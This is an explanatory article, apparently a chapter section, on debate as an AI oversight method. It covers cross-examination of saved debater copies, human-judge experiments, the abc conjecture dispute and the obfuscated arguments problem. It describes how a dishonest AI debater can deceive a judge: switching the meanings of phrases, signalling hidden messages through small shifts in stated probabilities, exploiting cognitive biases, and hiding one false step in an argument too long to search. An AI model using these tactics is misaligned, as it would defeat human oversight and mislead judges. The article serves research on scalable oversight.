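Another problem arises when answers depend on each other. Suppose the dishonest debater says that claims A and B are both true and that together they rule out the honest answer. The honest debater has other good reasons for that answer, so they know that A and B cannot both be true, but they don't know which is false. If they give each claim a 50 per cent chance of being true, a judge who treats the claims as independent will calculate a 25 per cent chance that both are true, even though the honest debater thinks the chance is zero.

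To let them say so, the team had both debaters answer each question on the assumption that its author's earlier answers were right. The honest debater then gives A a 50 per cent chance and gives B, assuming A, no chance at all:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) = 0.5 × 0 = 0.

The numbers now match what the honest debater believes. The judge can also see where to look, because the two sides disagree completely about whether B could be true if A is.

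### What the judge assumes

The first rules told judges that both debaters were trying to convince them and that exactly one was also trying to be helpful and truthful. Judges were therefore to rule against a debater if there was compelling evidence that the debater had lied or misled them, and they could accept as true anything the debaters agreed on. Barnes and colleagues thought that looking for signs of a lie would be much easier than weighing the overall strength of two arguments.

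The judge also gets the transcripts of the earlier rounds, but only as context for understanding the last one.

When both debaters are AI systems in training, both may be lying. The team argued that this does not change the best strategy. If judges prefer an honest debater to any dishonest one more than half the time, honesty is the winning strategy, however judges choose between two liars. But an AI system has to learn that strategy, and it may start out far from it. If judges reward only complete honesty, a debater that lies often gains nothing by lying less often.

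A commenter on the write-up suggested that two liars might still push each other towards honesty, because the one who lies more often will usually be caught first. The commenter added that this depends on judges punishing lies about minor points, which a debater caught lying will call irrelevant. abramdemski had a similar worry about judges who just vote for the answer they believe. If both systems are performing badly, catching one in a lie is weak evidence of which answer is right.

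Judges also need a rule for claims that nobody has challenged. In his reply to abramdemski, Christiano makes this rule depend on how many rounds remain. If no rounds remain, judges give their best guess from what they have read and accept a supporting claim only if it is evident to them. If *N* + 1 rounds remain and nobody has challenged anything, they assume that each debater could have defended every statement in a debate of *N* rounds. With one round left, debaters therefore do best with claims that they can support with obvious ones. Each additional round lets them use claims that need one more layer of support.

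Christiano said that this assumption would be false early in training. Even at the end of training, judges would know only that neither debater expected to gain much from a challenge. He called what the judge can infer when two conflicting answers both survive "basically the open research question". The judge can infer even less from an incompetent opponent's silence. Barnes said on AXRP that a win in a single transcript is evidence for an answer only if the other debater was raising all the relevant criticisms.

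If a debate ended early because the debaters had conceded every objection, the team told judges to assume that a full debate would probably have led them to accept any of those objections. The team also told them to assume that there were no other obvious objections they would have accepted.

Barnes and colleagues were "pretty sure" that it was wrong to tell judges that a conceded objection is probably right. In their example, a dishonest debater with a 10 per cent chance of winning gains by raising any objection with more than a 10 per cent chance of success. Suppose an objection has a 15 per cent chance. If the honest debater challenges it and the next round is about it, the honest debater's chance of winning falls from 90 per cent to 85. If they would still win 88 per cent of the time after conceding, they should concede. The judge, following the instructions, then thinks that the objection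 is probably right, although it had only a 15 per cent chance of success.

The instruction is hard to correct because a judge who takes the concession that seriously may no longer favour the honest answer 88 per cent of the time. If so, the honest debater would do better to challenge the objection. How judges should read a concession depends on when debaters concede, which depends on how they expect judges to read it.

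## Cross-examination to settle what a step means

Recursion separates a claim from the surrounding argument, and often the claim's meaning is clear only from that argument. Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters could exploit this ambiguity, and that it became a particular problem once debates had recursive rounds.

In the debate about primes, for example, the dishonest debater counted three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10", for a total of five. If the second range includes 5, the count of two is right (5 and 7), but the total is wrong because it counts 5 twice. If the range excludes 5, adding the counts is valid, but the second count is wrong because 7 is the only prime left. A dishonest debater would want to include 5 when defending the count and exclude it when defending the addition.

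A debater may claim that X is true and implies Y when X has two readings. One is true but does not imply Y, and the other implies Y but is false. The debater defends the true reading if the opponent challenges X, and switches to the false one if the opponent challenges the step from X to Y. A careful listener to an ordinary conversation might hear both defences and notice the switch, but the last round of a recursive debate, which decides the winner, contains only one of them.

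Asking which reading the debater meant works if there are only two readings and the judge has room to read the reply. But a debater has 250 characters to describe a concept the judge may never have seen, and the description usually fits several precise ideas. Judges can't simply punish vague statements either, because honest debaters also have to make them.

### The iceberg's displacement

In the debates about an iceberg with an air bubble, the phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg" had many reasonable meanings. The iceberg could be the ice alone or the ice with its trapped air. Its displacement could be the volume of ice below the waterline or the volume of water that its weight pushes aside, and the second is larger if some of the trapped air is below the waterline. Even "weight" could mean the pull of gravity or the slightly smaller downward force left after subtracting the buoyancy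 of the surrounding air.

One dishonest argument was that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills out of the tub. Suppose that the iceberg consists of 920 grams of ice, with a bubble of 200 cubic centimetres wholly below the waterline, and that water fills the hole when the air escapes. If we ignore the weight of the air, the volumes below the waterline, in cubic centimetres, are:

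| | Before the air escapes | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ice | 720 | 920 |
| Trapped air | 200 | 0 |
| Total | 920 | 920 |

The displacement of the ice increases, as the dishonest debater said, but the total displacement, which determines the water level, stays the same. The dishonest debater could talk about the ice when the honest debater disputed the increase, and about the whole iceberg when the honest debater disputed the spill.

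The honest debater could try to explain to the judge that the opponent's main argument needed the total displacement to rise, but that the opponent was now defending only a rise in the ice's displacement. Barnes and colleagues thought this might work sometimes but found it unreliable. They expected worse trouble with harder concepts, since volume and displacement are fairly easy for a judge to understand.

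### Questioning a copy

Barnes first wanted debaters to write down, before the debate began, every claim they would need. She gave this up because a debate can go in too many directions for anyone to prepare a claim for each. She told Filan that Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, solved the problem by suggesting that they question a version of the debater that did not yet know what came later in the debate.

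The procedure, called cross-examination, has four steps:

1. Whenever a debater writes an argument, an objection or an answer, the organisers save a copy of the debater as they were at that moment.
2. Later, the opponent picks one of these texts and writes a question about it, in at most 200 characters.
3. The copy replies in at most 200 characters, without knowing which claim the debate has turned to since.
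4. The opponent may repeat the question about ten times and show the judge whichever reply they like, in place of an argument of their own.

Language models, unlike people, can be copied like this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that one can run the same model twice or, more efficiently, delete the earlier messages of the debate from its input. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the method as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and asking it to commit to whether a statement is true.

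A statement then means whatever its author would have said it meant immediately after writing it. The copy isn't told whether the opponent will attack X or the step from X to Y, so it cannot choose the reading that best avoids the attack. If it always gives the same reading, the opponent attacks whichever part is false under that reading. If its replies vary, the opponent keeps asking until two of them conflict. A copy that picks between two readings at random has a 1 in 512 chance of giving the same reply ten times.

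The judge doesn't see most of this questioning, so that part takes none of the judge's time. The questioning also discourages evasion. If a copy of a debater refuses to say whether a claim is true, the opponent can quote the refusal when the debater tries to rely on that claim.

But a dishonest debater can also question copies of its opponent. Because it may choose which one of ten replies to show the judge, it can look for a careless one. If an honest debater answers one question in 20 badly, at least one of its ten replies will be bad about 40 per cent of the time.

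### Three replies about the iceberg

Barnes and colleagues work through what happens when the honest debater asks a copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the volume of ice and air below the waterline or only the volume of ice.

If the copy usually answers that it means only the ice's displacement, the honest debater quotes that answer and accepts that this displacement increases. They then attack the conclusion that water spills, because it requires the total displacement to increase.

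If the copy's usual answer is "ice and air", the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water. The air does not sink lower, because it escapes. In the example above, the total is 920 cubic centimetres before and after.

The copy may also refuse to answer or say that neither meaning is right. The honest debater then rewords the question to address the complaint and, if that fails, shows the judge the refusal as evidence of evasion. The team only hoped this would work. Judges of free-text debates had already struggled to tell feigned confusion from real confusion. Telling them apart should be somewhat easier here, because the copy is asked about a sentence it has just written.

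### Computations too large to read

Halving a computation works when both debaters can state exactly what the machine's memory contained at the midpoint. Barnes and colleagues consider a computation of 2ⁿ steps with a memory too large for the judge to read. Refereed computation handles this by having each party commit to the whole memory with a fingerprint. Debaters who use only words have no such fingerprint, so they can only describe the memory vaguely.

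The first split still works. The dishonest debater gives the correct starting state, an incorrect final state and a vague midpoint. Running the machine forwards from the start gives one exact midpoint. If its steps are reversible, running it backwards from the false final state gives another. The two midpoints differ in at least one bit, so the honest debater asks for the value of a bit where they differ. The error is in the second half if the answer matches the forward version, and in the first half if it matches the backward version.

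After another split or two, the beginning, middle and end of the disputed stretch may all be vague. A huge number of exact midpoints may follow from some reading of the beginning, and a huge number of others may lead to some reading of the end, but none does both. Each answer about a single bit then leaves too many possibilities on both sides, so the honest debater can't work out which half to challenge by asking any feasible number of questions.

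Copies saved at the start of the debate solve this. Suppose the dishonest debater has a particular state in mind for every moment of the computation, and the copies report each bit of that state correctly more than half the time. The honest debater can then treat these states as a written record and halve it as usual until it reaches a faulty step. The judge has to read only the few bits that step uses.

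If the dishonest debater gives the bits in the record, the judge sees that the step is wrong. If they change a bit to repair the step, the honest debater asks copies from the start of the debate for that bit. Each reply contradicts the change more than half the time, so the chance that none of ten replies contradicts it is less than one in a thousand.

This argument requires the honest debater to know what the opponent's copies will say. Barnes and colleagues assume it does, because the debaters are copies of the same model. One reader objected that two copies told to race on different puzzles would each study only their own. Someone suggested in reply that the debaters could share a model's internal activations as well as its weights, but acknowledged "a fair amount of uncertainty" about such details.

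### From PSPACE to NEXP

The original theorem showed that debate can settle questions in PSPACE. Barnes and colleagues claim that cross-examination raises this to NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time). A question is in NEXP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer could check in exponential time, however hard the proof is to find. One example is whether a sudoku with an exponentially large grid has a solution, which would be too long for anyone to read in full.

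Suppose a short rule describes a map with 2¹⁰⁰ regions, and one debater says the map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match. The opponent asks one copy of the debater for the colour of one region and another copy for the colour of a neighbouring region. If three colours are not enough, any complete colouring the debater has in mind gives some pair of neighbours the same colour. An opponent who knows the colouring can ask about that pair, and the judge needs to read only two colours. If the copies invent colours as they go, the opponent can ask several of them about the same region until their answers conflict. Without copies, a debater asked about both regions could name two different colours.

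*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) lists what various AI safety proposals can achieve in theory and includes cross-examination as a separate form of debate. Hubinger's follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, puts ordinary debate under PSPACE and debate with cross-examination under NEXP, which contains all of PSPACE and, computer scientists widely believe, much more. The result has a published proof, although one reader of the write-up found it hard to parse and asked for a version in standard terms.

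These rankings assume that the models can be arbitrarily powerful and play perfectly. Hubinger defines a method as reaching a class if a judge with limited computing power can set up the game so that every perfect player answers the questions in that class correctly. The judge need not be able to check the answers. A commenter argued that nobody can build a machine that plays perfectly on such hard problems, so arguments about perfect play cannot show that the machines people do build are safe. Another replied that it is still useful to know what a training method rewards at its best.

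The debater in the map example would have to hold 2¹⁰⁰ colours in mind, and the opponent would have to find the two that clash. Barnes told Filan that unlimited computing power was "obviously" an unreasonable assumption. According to *Debate update*, if the honest debater's power is limited, a judge can trust only conclusions in a much smaller class, MA. Each conclusion in MA has a proof short enough for the judge to check, with random sampling allowed.

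Cross-examination is also useful when the honest debater can do only a feasible amount of work. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues compared two protocols with this limit. The judge's work grows with the memory the computation uses in the protocol without cross-examination, while in the other it depends on the length of a single question put to human judgement and, only logarithmically, on the number of steps. In the protocol with cross-examination, one debater writes out the whole computation, which commits that debater to every step, and the other points to one mistake. Their definition of cross-examination also allows the judge to look up single places in a long transcript.

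They also used copies to stop debaters from choosing the results of random steps. For a coin toss, for example, one debater first states the probability of heads. Each debater then asks a copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. The debaters add the two numbers and subtract 1 if the total exceeds 1. Neither copy knows the other's number, so the result is random if either of them chose at random. The debater who stated the probability must write heads if the result is no larger than that probability and tails otherwise, so a debater who wanted a hundred heads in a row would soon have to write tails.

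The opponent can still dispute the stated probability, and the judge then estimates it by sampling. The number of samples doesn't grow with the length of the computation, but it can be very large. If an error in the human judgements can change the probability of the final answer by no more than the size of that error, the formula gives about 20 million samples.

### Substitutes for people

Since the first debaters were people, Barnes and colleagues designed two games that were meant to create the same incentives without copies.

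The first relies on good faith. When a debater gives an unexpected answer about an earlier statement, everyone goes back to the round in which the debater made it. The debater confirms what the statement meant, and the debate restarts from there so the opponent can choose different moves. If the debate then ends without another surprise, each side could predict every answer it wanted to use. This has the same effect as making both sides commit to their answers in advance.

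A losing debater could keep going back to prevent the debate from ending. In the rules, the team therefore asked both sides not to do this, and to talk enough beforehand that they rarely surprise each other. The team accepted this reliance on good faith because the rules only had to imitate a mechanism that AI debaters could follow without it. Still, the rules depend on a person paid to deceive the judge being fair about when a deception has been caught.

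The second game uses teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room while the other two debate and write notes, hidden from the judge, about what they mean. Suppose Ann suspects Bob of changing the meaning of something he said in round 2. She asks a question about it. Bob answers, and so does his partner, after reading the debate and the notes up to that point. Ann's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, without being told who wrote which, and guesses which came from Bob's partner. If the guess is correct, Ann's team wins the debate.

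If Bob has changed his meaning to suit the later rounds, his answer should look different from his partner's, and Ann's partner should guess correctly more than half the time. The team had not tested this game when they published it, and readers soon found problems.

The most serious problem was that a blind guess is right half the time. A dishonest team with a 10 per cent chance of persuading the judge could raise its chance of winning to 50 per cent by making a baseless challenge, even if a wrong guess lost the debate. The reader who raised this called it a "fatal flaw" and said that a baseless challenge should have almost no chance of winning. Allowing only one challenge per debate would not help, because a dishonest team might use it early so that the honest team could not.

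A challenge also gives information to the partner who was out of the room, so debaters in difficulty could use one just to let their partner read the debate.

Another reader suggested yes-or-no questions. Bob and his partner would both answer, and Ann would win outright if they disagreed. But Ann could ask something so unclear that two honest people might well disagree, such as whether a tree falling in an empty forest makes a sound. Bob and his partner could also agree to answer "yes" to everything. Randomly reversing the question for one of them would defeat that plan unless they could tell which version was reversed.

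Yes-or-no questions may also miss the deception the game was meant to catch. In a word-guessing game, a cheat can change the secret word whenever the other player gets close, as long as the new word fits every answer given so far. If the cheat's partner has to name the word from the cheat's notes, the notes must contain one. A yes-or-no question is a weaker test, because the partner may guess the cheat's answer.

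### A game that may never settle

Barnes and colleagues also suspected that the game with copies has no equilibrium, meaning no combination of strategies that neither side would want to change. A dishonest debater's copies need to agree with each other, or the opponent will show the judge a contradiction. But the opponent is also a copy, so it can predict whatever they would agree on.

The researchers' example is rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of one another. Teammates must make the same move or lose, and they can't agree on it in secret. If one team always plays rock, the other can work this out and play paper. If teammates choose at random to avoid being predictable, they match only a third of the time. Every plan therefore has a counter, which can itself be countered.

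The conclusion depends on what counts as a change of strategy. If only one player could change at a time, all four playing rock would be stable, because anyone who switched would break up their own team. Training a model can change both teammates together, so they can move from rock to paper. Training might then cycle between strategies instead of settling on honesty, and the honest debater's knowledge of how the opponent will answer would keep going out of date. The researchers expected "strange and/or unstable behaviour" and also worried that cross-examination might give dishonest debaters new ways to delay a debate or force a draw.

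### What has been tested

A search of research from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment in which debaters questioned copies of a language model about a derivation. The UK AI Security Institute lists cross-examination among the debate protocols in its research programme on complexity theory. In their 2026 paper on the judge's time, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use "cross-examination" for debates in which the computation is fully written out, and they report no test with models.

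Another theoretical paper, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026), found a limit of the protocol with random steps that applies even when the verdict is correct. The judge tolerates small errors in the stated probabilities, so a debater can nudge each probability slightly up or down to send a message unrelated to the question. The amount of information sent can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and the debater can still win. To limit this, Holland and colleagues have the cross-examiner look for errors that persist over several rounds, which gives the judge more work.

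The evidence from people is informal. Barnes and colleagues wrote that cross-examination seemed promising in several practical examples, but they did not say how many debates used it or how often the judges were right. Barnes told Filan that cross-examination was the rule she was most pleased with.

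## Whether judging one step helped human judges

Barnes and colleagues thought that structured debates worked better than free text, but they published no figures to show it. Their target was 90 per cent correct verdicts, yet neither of their two write-ups gives the share judges got right once debates had recursion and cross-examination. In the first, they wrote only that cross-examination "seems to help in practice". *Debate update* lists each problem beside the rule the team added to fix it. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that ambiguity and loss of focus were problems "we think we just fixed" by changing the rules.

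The team wanted a format to be reliable in its internal debates before running larger trials, but it ran into long arguments in which neither debater could find the error. It published no large trial and no comparison between judges who decided from the last round and judges who weighed the whole debate. The evidence that one step is easier to judge is therefore the impression of people who knew the right answers, had written the rules and sometimes played both sides.

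### An experiment with film reviews

The closest measured test came from Ought, a research organisation studying whether a group can do difficult intellectual work when each member sees only a small part of it. Ought published the results in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*.

For each trial, an expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a main claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90 per cent sure whether the claim was true or false. The expert then built a claim tree, in which sub-claims supported the main claim and quotations from the review supported each sub-claim. A second expert tried to undermine every step, using only quotations from the review.

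The participants acting as judges did not see the review or the rest of the tree. Some saw the main claim with its sub-claims and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the sub-claims were true. Others saw one sub-claim with its quotations and estimated how likely the sub-claim was given the quotations. For comparison, Ought also showed participants the main claim alone, or the main claim with quotations but no sub-claims.

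The analysis covered 2,722 judgments across 49 trees, 24 with true main claims and 25 with false ones. In the version with sub-claims, trees averaged 4.2 steps, and each step received about 7.5 judgments.

Ought accepted a main claim only if the judges accepted every step beneath it. This weakest-step rule suits a derivation, where one bad step breaks the argument, but it also rejects a true claim whenever judges wrongly reject a single step. If judges accept a sound step nine times out of ten and their mistakes are independent, a true claim with four steps passes only 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴).

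The researchers also had to turn several estimates for a step into one verdict. They ranked the estimates, took the value at a chosen point in the ranking, and accepted the step if that value was above a chosen threshold. For example, if four participants gave estimates of 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, the value a quarter of the way up the ranking would be 17.5 per cent.

### How accurate the judges were

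Participants who saw only the main claim could not tell whether it was true. Their median estimate was 50 per cent for true and false claims alike. When they had to choose, they were right about 20 claims out of 51. (There were 51 trees to begin with, but two had too few judgments for the main analysis.)

The table gives the results with the settings Ought chose separately for each version. Ought aimed to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80 per cent of the accepted claims true. The first two rows cover all 51 trees.

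| What participants saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim only | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 |
| Main claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 |
| One step of a tree with sub-claims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 |

Seeing some evidence probably helped the judges, but the experiment does not show that splitting the argument into sub-claims did. Accuracy was 0.69 with the split and 0.65 without it, and Ought could not say whether the two versions really differed. With the split, judges gave 34 correct verdicts out of 49, while rejecting every claim would have given 25. They accepted only one of the 25 false claims but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones.

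These figures are probably too high, because the researchers fitted the settings to the same trees they used to measure accuracy. The best setting for trees with sub-claims was also strict, failing a step if almost any one participant put it below 23 per cent. Under three other settings, accuracy was 0.67, 0.59 and 0.55. Anyone using the method on questions without known answers would have to choose a setting in advance, and most possible settings performed poorly.

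If a step's score is the value a quarter of the way up the ranking, nine of the trees for false claims had a step that scored below 25 per cent, compared with one of the trees for true claims. So people can sometimes recognise a bad step without seeing the rest of the argument.

People gave very different estimates of the probability that the same step was true. The average was usually above 50 per cent, even for claims that the experts had written to be false. Nearly everyone thought certain true claims were true, but people never agreed as widely that a false claim was false. People appear inclined to accept a step they see on its own, which would make them worse at catching false ones.

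### Where the judges went wrong

To study the mistakes, Ought used the value a quarter of the way up the ranking and a threshold of 50 per cent. It counted nine false claims that the judges had accepted and 12 true ones that they had rejected. (The accuracy of 0.59 reported for this setting fits eight false claims, not nine.)

In eight of the nine cases, participants overlooked missing evidence. In eight, a single step was still too complex. Seven trees had both problems.

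One false claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. According to the sub-claims, the reviewer emphasised the film's political statements about Chinese history and its criticism of Chinese communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. The sub-claims sound convincing, but they don't establish what the reviewer was excited to see spread, which was the film's artistic treatment of history. The participants missed this gap, and the second expert could not point it out because no sentence in the review described it.

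The physics team's rules would have let an honest debater state this objection in words, or make the next round about whether the sub-claims supported the answer. Ought suggested a similar fix, letting the second expert make claims as well as quote, but had not tried it.

Another false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, and mentioned that one was a college graduate. But the clues were scattered through the review, and a rebuttal could quote only 200 characters. Many of the false claims had the same structure. If S is the claim, q a short quotation and t the full text of the review, then

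P(S given q) > 0.6, but P(S given q and t) < 0.1.

A judge who sees only the quotation is right to think the claim is probably true. Reading the quotation more carefully would not help, because the evidence against the claim is somewhere else.

The 12 rejections of true claims had more varied causes. In six, the evidence was too ambiguous or indirect for a small tree. For example, a critic may spend two paragraphs describing the scenes that make a film daring without ever calling it daring. Each sentence is then only weak evidence, so a few short quotations cannot reproduce the effect of the full passage. In five, it was unclear whether the main claim was true. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed substantially to eight of the 12.

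### How this differs from a debate over a derivation

In a debate, somebody who knows the whole argument picks the weakest step, and the judge rules only on that one. The participants in the film experiment collectively ruled on every step, so a true claim could fail at any of four or five places, and nobody could answer a rebuttal. A debate might do better for both reasons. It might also do worse, because a dishonest debater would choose words to mislead the judge and could challenge a true claim that is hard to defend.

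Debates also take fewer people to study. Barnes told Filan that a tree with 30 claims would need 30 people, so that none of them knew the context of the others' work. A debate over the same tree needs two debaters and a judge.

The steps differed from those of a derivation, where adding more text cannot undo a valid inference. For instance, 15 + 6 is 21 whatever else is on the page. The claim about the activists, however, was reasonable given the quotations but not given the whole review. A judge of derivations should therefore be safe from this kind of error if the debaters state each step in full. Arguments about physics in ordinary language often don't do that. The iceberg argument, for example, looked sound until somebody mentioned the surrounding air.

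### What the judge loses with the context

A judge who sees only the disputed step may not realise that a debater has changed the meaning of a phrase such as "the iceberg's displacement". Cross-examination lets the honest debater expose the change, but the judge still depends on that debater to notice it.

A judge who sees only one step also cannot check it against the rest of the argument. When a long argument leads to an absurd result, an ordinary reader goes back and looks harder at the steps that seemed fine the first time, but the judge of a single step doesn't see the result. This also has a benefit, because a judge who doesn't know the conclusion cannot accept a step merely because they like the conclusion.

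When a debate narrows to one step, the judge takes the unchallenged answers on trust, and so can judge the debate correctly without understanding why the answer is right, as Barnes told Filan. Judging the last step may also require great confidence, because in the long physics arguments judges often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single claim to favour the honest side.

Giving the judge the whole debate has a drawback too, because it leaves more room for persuasive style. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with 68 debates that language models wrote about four detective stories. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, the researchers had one side rewritten to exploit a known bias, by repeating an early framing, adding length, using jargon or committing logical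 fallacies. Each of 369 participants read one debate and named the culprit.

The rewriting moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect by itself. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the effect may be smaller in typical rewritten debates.

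Participants were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41 per cent when it spoke second. The speaking order never changed within a story, so these figures compare two stories with two others, which may have been harder. The difference is therefore weak evidence for the physics team's decision to have both debaters write at once.

The participants read all six speeches before deciding, so the study did not test how well people judge a single step. A 250-character limit would prevent a debater from winning by length alone. But a fallacy or an impressive technical term still fits into one step, and it may mislead a judge more easily without the context.

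### The dispute over Corollary 3.12

The physics team was fairly confident that debate would work for formal mathematics. But in one famous case, mathematicians narrowed a dispute over a very long proof to a single step and still could not agree.

The abc conjecture concerns positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* that have no common factor and satisfy *a* + *b* = *c*. It compares *c* with *r*, the product of the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*. In 5 + 27 = 32, for example, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so *r* is 30, slightly less than *c*. According to the conjecture, *c* is rarely much larger than *r*: for any fixed power greater than 1, *c* exceeds *r* raised to that power in only finitely many cases.

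In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a mathematician at Kyoto University, released four papers that he said proved the abc conjecture. The papers relied heavily on his earlier work and used so much new terminology that many experts could not tell which points they needed to check. Project LANA (2026), a group of mathematicians examining the proof, estimates in its interim report that the full argument would fill hundreds or thousands of pages.

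In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days in Kyoto discussing the papers with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Scholze and Stix concluded that there was a serious gap between Theorem 3.11 of the third paper and Corollary 3.12, the inequality that leads to the abc conjecture, and that no minor correction would close it. Mochizuki replied that they had simplified the theory by treating objects as the same when it must keep them distinct, and had therefore missed its point.

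The two sides had found the disputed step, but this did not settle the matter for anyone else. A journal published the papers in 2021, but some leading experts still regarded the proof as incomplete. According to Project LANA, many third parties lacked a version of the argument clear enough to check either side's claims.

In the free functor example, the judge can treat the unfamiliar words as labels because the inference holds whatever they mean. Here the disagreement is about what the objects are and when two of them count as the same. This matters even in a much simpler case. Doubling every number on a line preserves their order and their sums, since 2*x* + 2*y* = 2*z* whenever *x* + *y* = *z*. In that sense the doubled line has the same structure as the original, or is isomorphic to it. But 3 on the original line corresponds to 6 on the doubled one, so nobody can compare sizes across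 the lines without first fixing how they match up.

Project LANA has narrowed the dispute further. Its members, who include Hoshi, hope eventually to check the passage from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12 in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. At a meeting in San Diego in February 2026, they traced their difficulty to one question, whether two routes through a certain diagram give the same result after allowing for three kinds of indeterminacy in the theory. They thought the papers did not fully prove that the results are the same. Their doubt is close to Scholze and Stix's objection but differs in several essential respects.

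After the meeting Adam Topaz, one of the members, wrote the logic leading up to this point as Lean code, and Mochizuki's side drafted code to fill the gap. Mochizuki's *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026) presents Lean as a tool for communication as well as verification, and outlines code for reaching Corollary 3.12 from an intermediate point labelled 3.11.5. Project LANA welcomed the exchange, but the draft still contained many unexplained parts and was not a complete proof. In July 2026 the group had not reached a final judgement on the theory, and could not say whether the gap lay in the proof or in its own understanding. *Eine neue Geometrie*, in the German magazine Spektrum, also says the claimed proof divides specialists, which is a separate matter from whether the conjecture is true.

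Even the location of the gap is disputed. The proof compares quantities from many "arithmetic holomorphic structures". According to *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025), Mochizuki has not adequately established that two or more of these exist, so Theorem 3.11 itself lacks a complete proof. If this is right, a debate confined to the step from the theorem to the corollary would have assumed the theorem without examining the gap in its proof.

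A single step can also be very large. Debaters in the physics experiments had 250 characters per argument. Project LANA took about 50 pages to explain one inference, and still left much of the background unexplained and replaced some of Mochizuki's objects with simpler ones. The group believes these changes preserve the essence of the argument, though it accepts that every simplification loses some information. Mochizuki's complaint about Scholze and Stix was that their simplifications lost something essential. A judge who can understand only a simplified version of a step cannot use that version to decide whether the simplification was fair.

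This is only one case, and it is famous partly because mathematicians usually settle such disputes much sooner. The dispute also followed none of the physics team's rules. Neither side had to fix its definitions in advance, and nobody could question a copy of Mochizuki about what he had meant. Lean provides some of that discipline, because it rejects a statement unless every object in it has a definite type. Still, the people trying to judge the step were professional mathematicians, and nearly eight years passed between the visit to Kyoto and the meeting in San Diego.

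## Long derivations in which nobody can find the error

Unlike the critics in the abc conjecture dispute, the honest debater in one of the OpenAI team's 2019 physics debates could not point to a particular step as wrong. The question was whether water would squirt farther from one of two pipes than from the other. Barnes, who played both sides, was confident that without friction or other energy losses both jets had to reach equally far, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine.

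To argue the dishonest side, Barnes could use Bernoulli's principle, which states that when a fluid flows without losing energy or changing height, its pressure is lower where it moves faster. Applied to the two pipes, the principle seemed to imply that one had higher pressure and would therefore squirt water farther. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong, because any real difference between the jets had to come from energy loss, and the argument assumed there was none. But she could not say which claim in the argument was false.

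The team's rules gave an honest debater no way to use that knowledge. Barnes and colleagues assumed that an argument was correct if the other side could not show a flaw in it. The honest debater could still tell the judge about the perpetual motion machine, and the judge might find that more convincing in this case. But the judge would then be comparing the strength of two whole arguments, and the team had introduced recursion to avoid such comparisons.

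A year later, in *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem and reported that they had no fix for it. Both debaters know that the conclusion of an obfuscated argument is wrong, but neither knows which steps are false. A few false steps are enough to make the argument fail, and it is too long for anyone to find them by searching. The honest debater can truthfully say only that each step has a small chance of being false. Whenever the argument branches, they have to guess which branch to attack, and after a wrong guess the debate never returns to the error.

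Irving and others had raised this possibility in theory several years earlier, because the best move in a debate may take more computation than the debaters can do. Barnes and Christiano observed that people can often construct such arguments in ordinary language.

### One false claim among 1,024

A debater can hide an error using logic alone. Suppose the dishonest debater has to defend a false claim F. They choose a proposition A that both debaters think is 50 per cent likely to be true, then assert A and "A implies F".

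Since F is false, exactly one of the two claims, A and "A implies F", is false. In logic, "A implies F" is false exactly when A is true and F is false, so here it is false if A is true and true if A is false. A debater who doesn't know whether A is true therefore can't tell which claim is false.

The dishonest debater then supports each claim in the same way, using two more propositions, B and C, that are also 50 per cent likely. Writing ⇒ for "implies", the four claims are:

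- 1.1: B ⇒ A
- 1.2: (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- 2.1: C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- 2.2: (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Claims 1.1 and 1.2 together give A, and claims 2.1 and 2.2 together give A ⇒ F. The truth table covers every case, given that F is false:

| A | B | C | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | either | true | true | true | **false** | true |
| true | either | false | true | true | true | **false** |
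| false | true | either | **false** | true | true | true |
| false | false | either | true | **false** | true | true |

Each row has a 25 per cent chance if A, B and C are independent. So one of the four claims is always false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

The debater can keep splitting claims this way to any depth. Any claim X follows from P ⇒ X and (P ⇒ X) ⇒ X, whatever P is. If X is true, both of these are true. If X is false, exactly one is false: the first if P is true, and the second if P is false. So if the original claim is false, the tree has exactly one false leaf, however large it grows.

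A tree of depth 10 has 1,024 leaves. An honest debater who guesses at every branch has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false one. Otherwise, the judge finds that the honest debater has ended up disputing something true. The dishonest debater has little work to do, because the full tree contains 1,023 propositions like A, B and C, but a debate follows one path and needs only ten of them.

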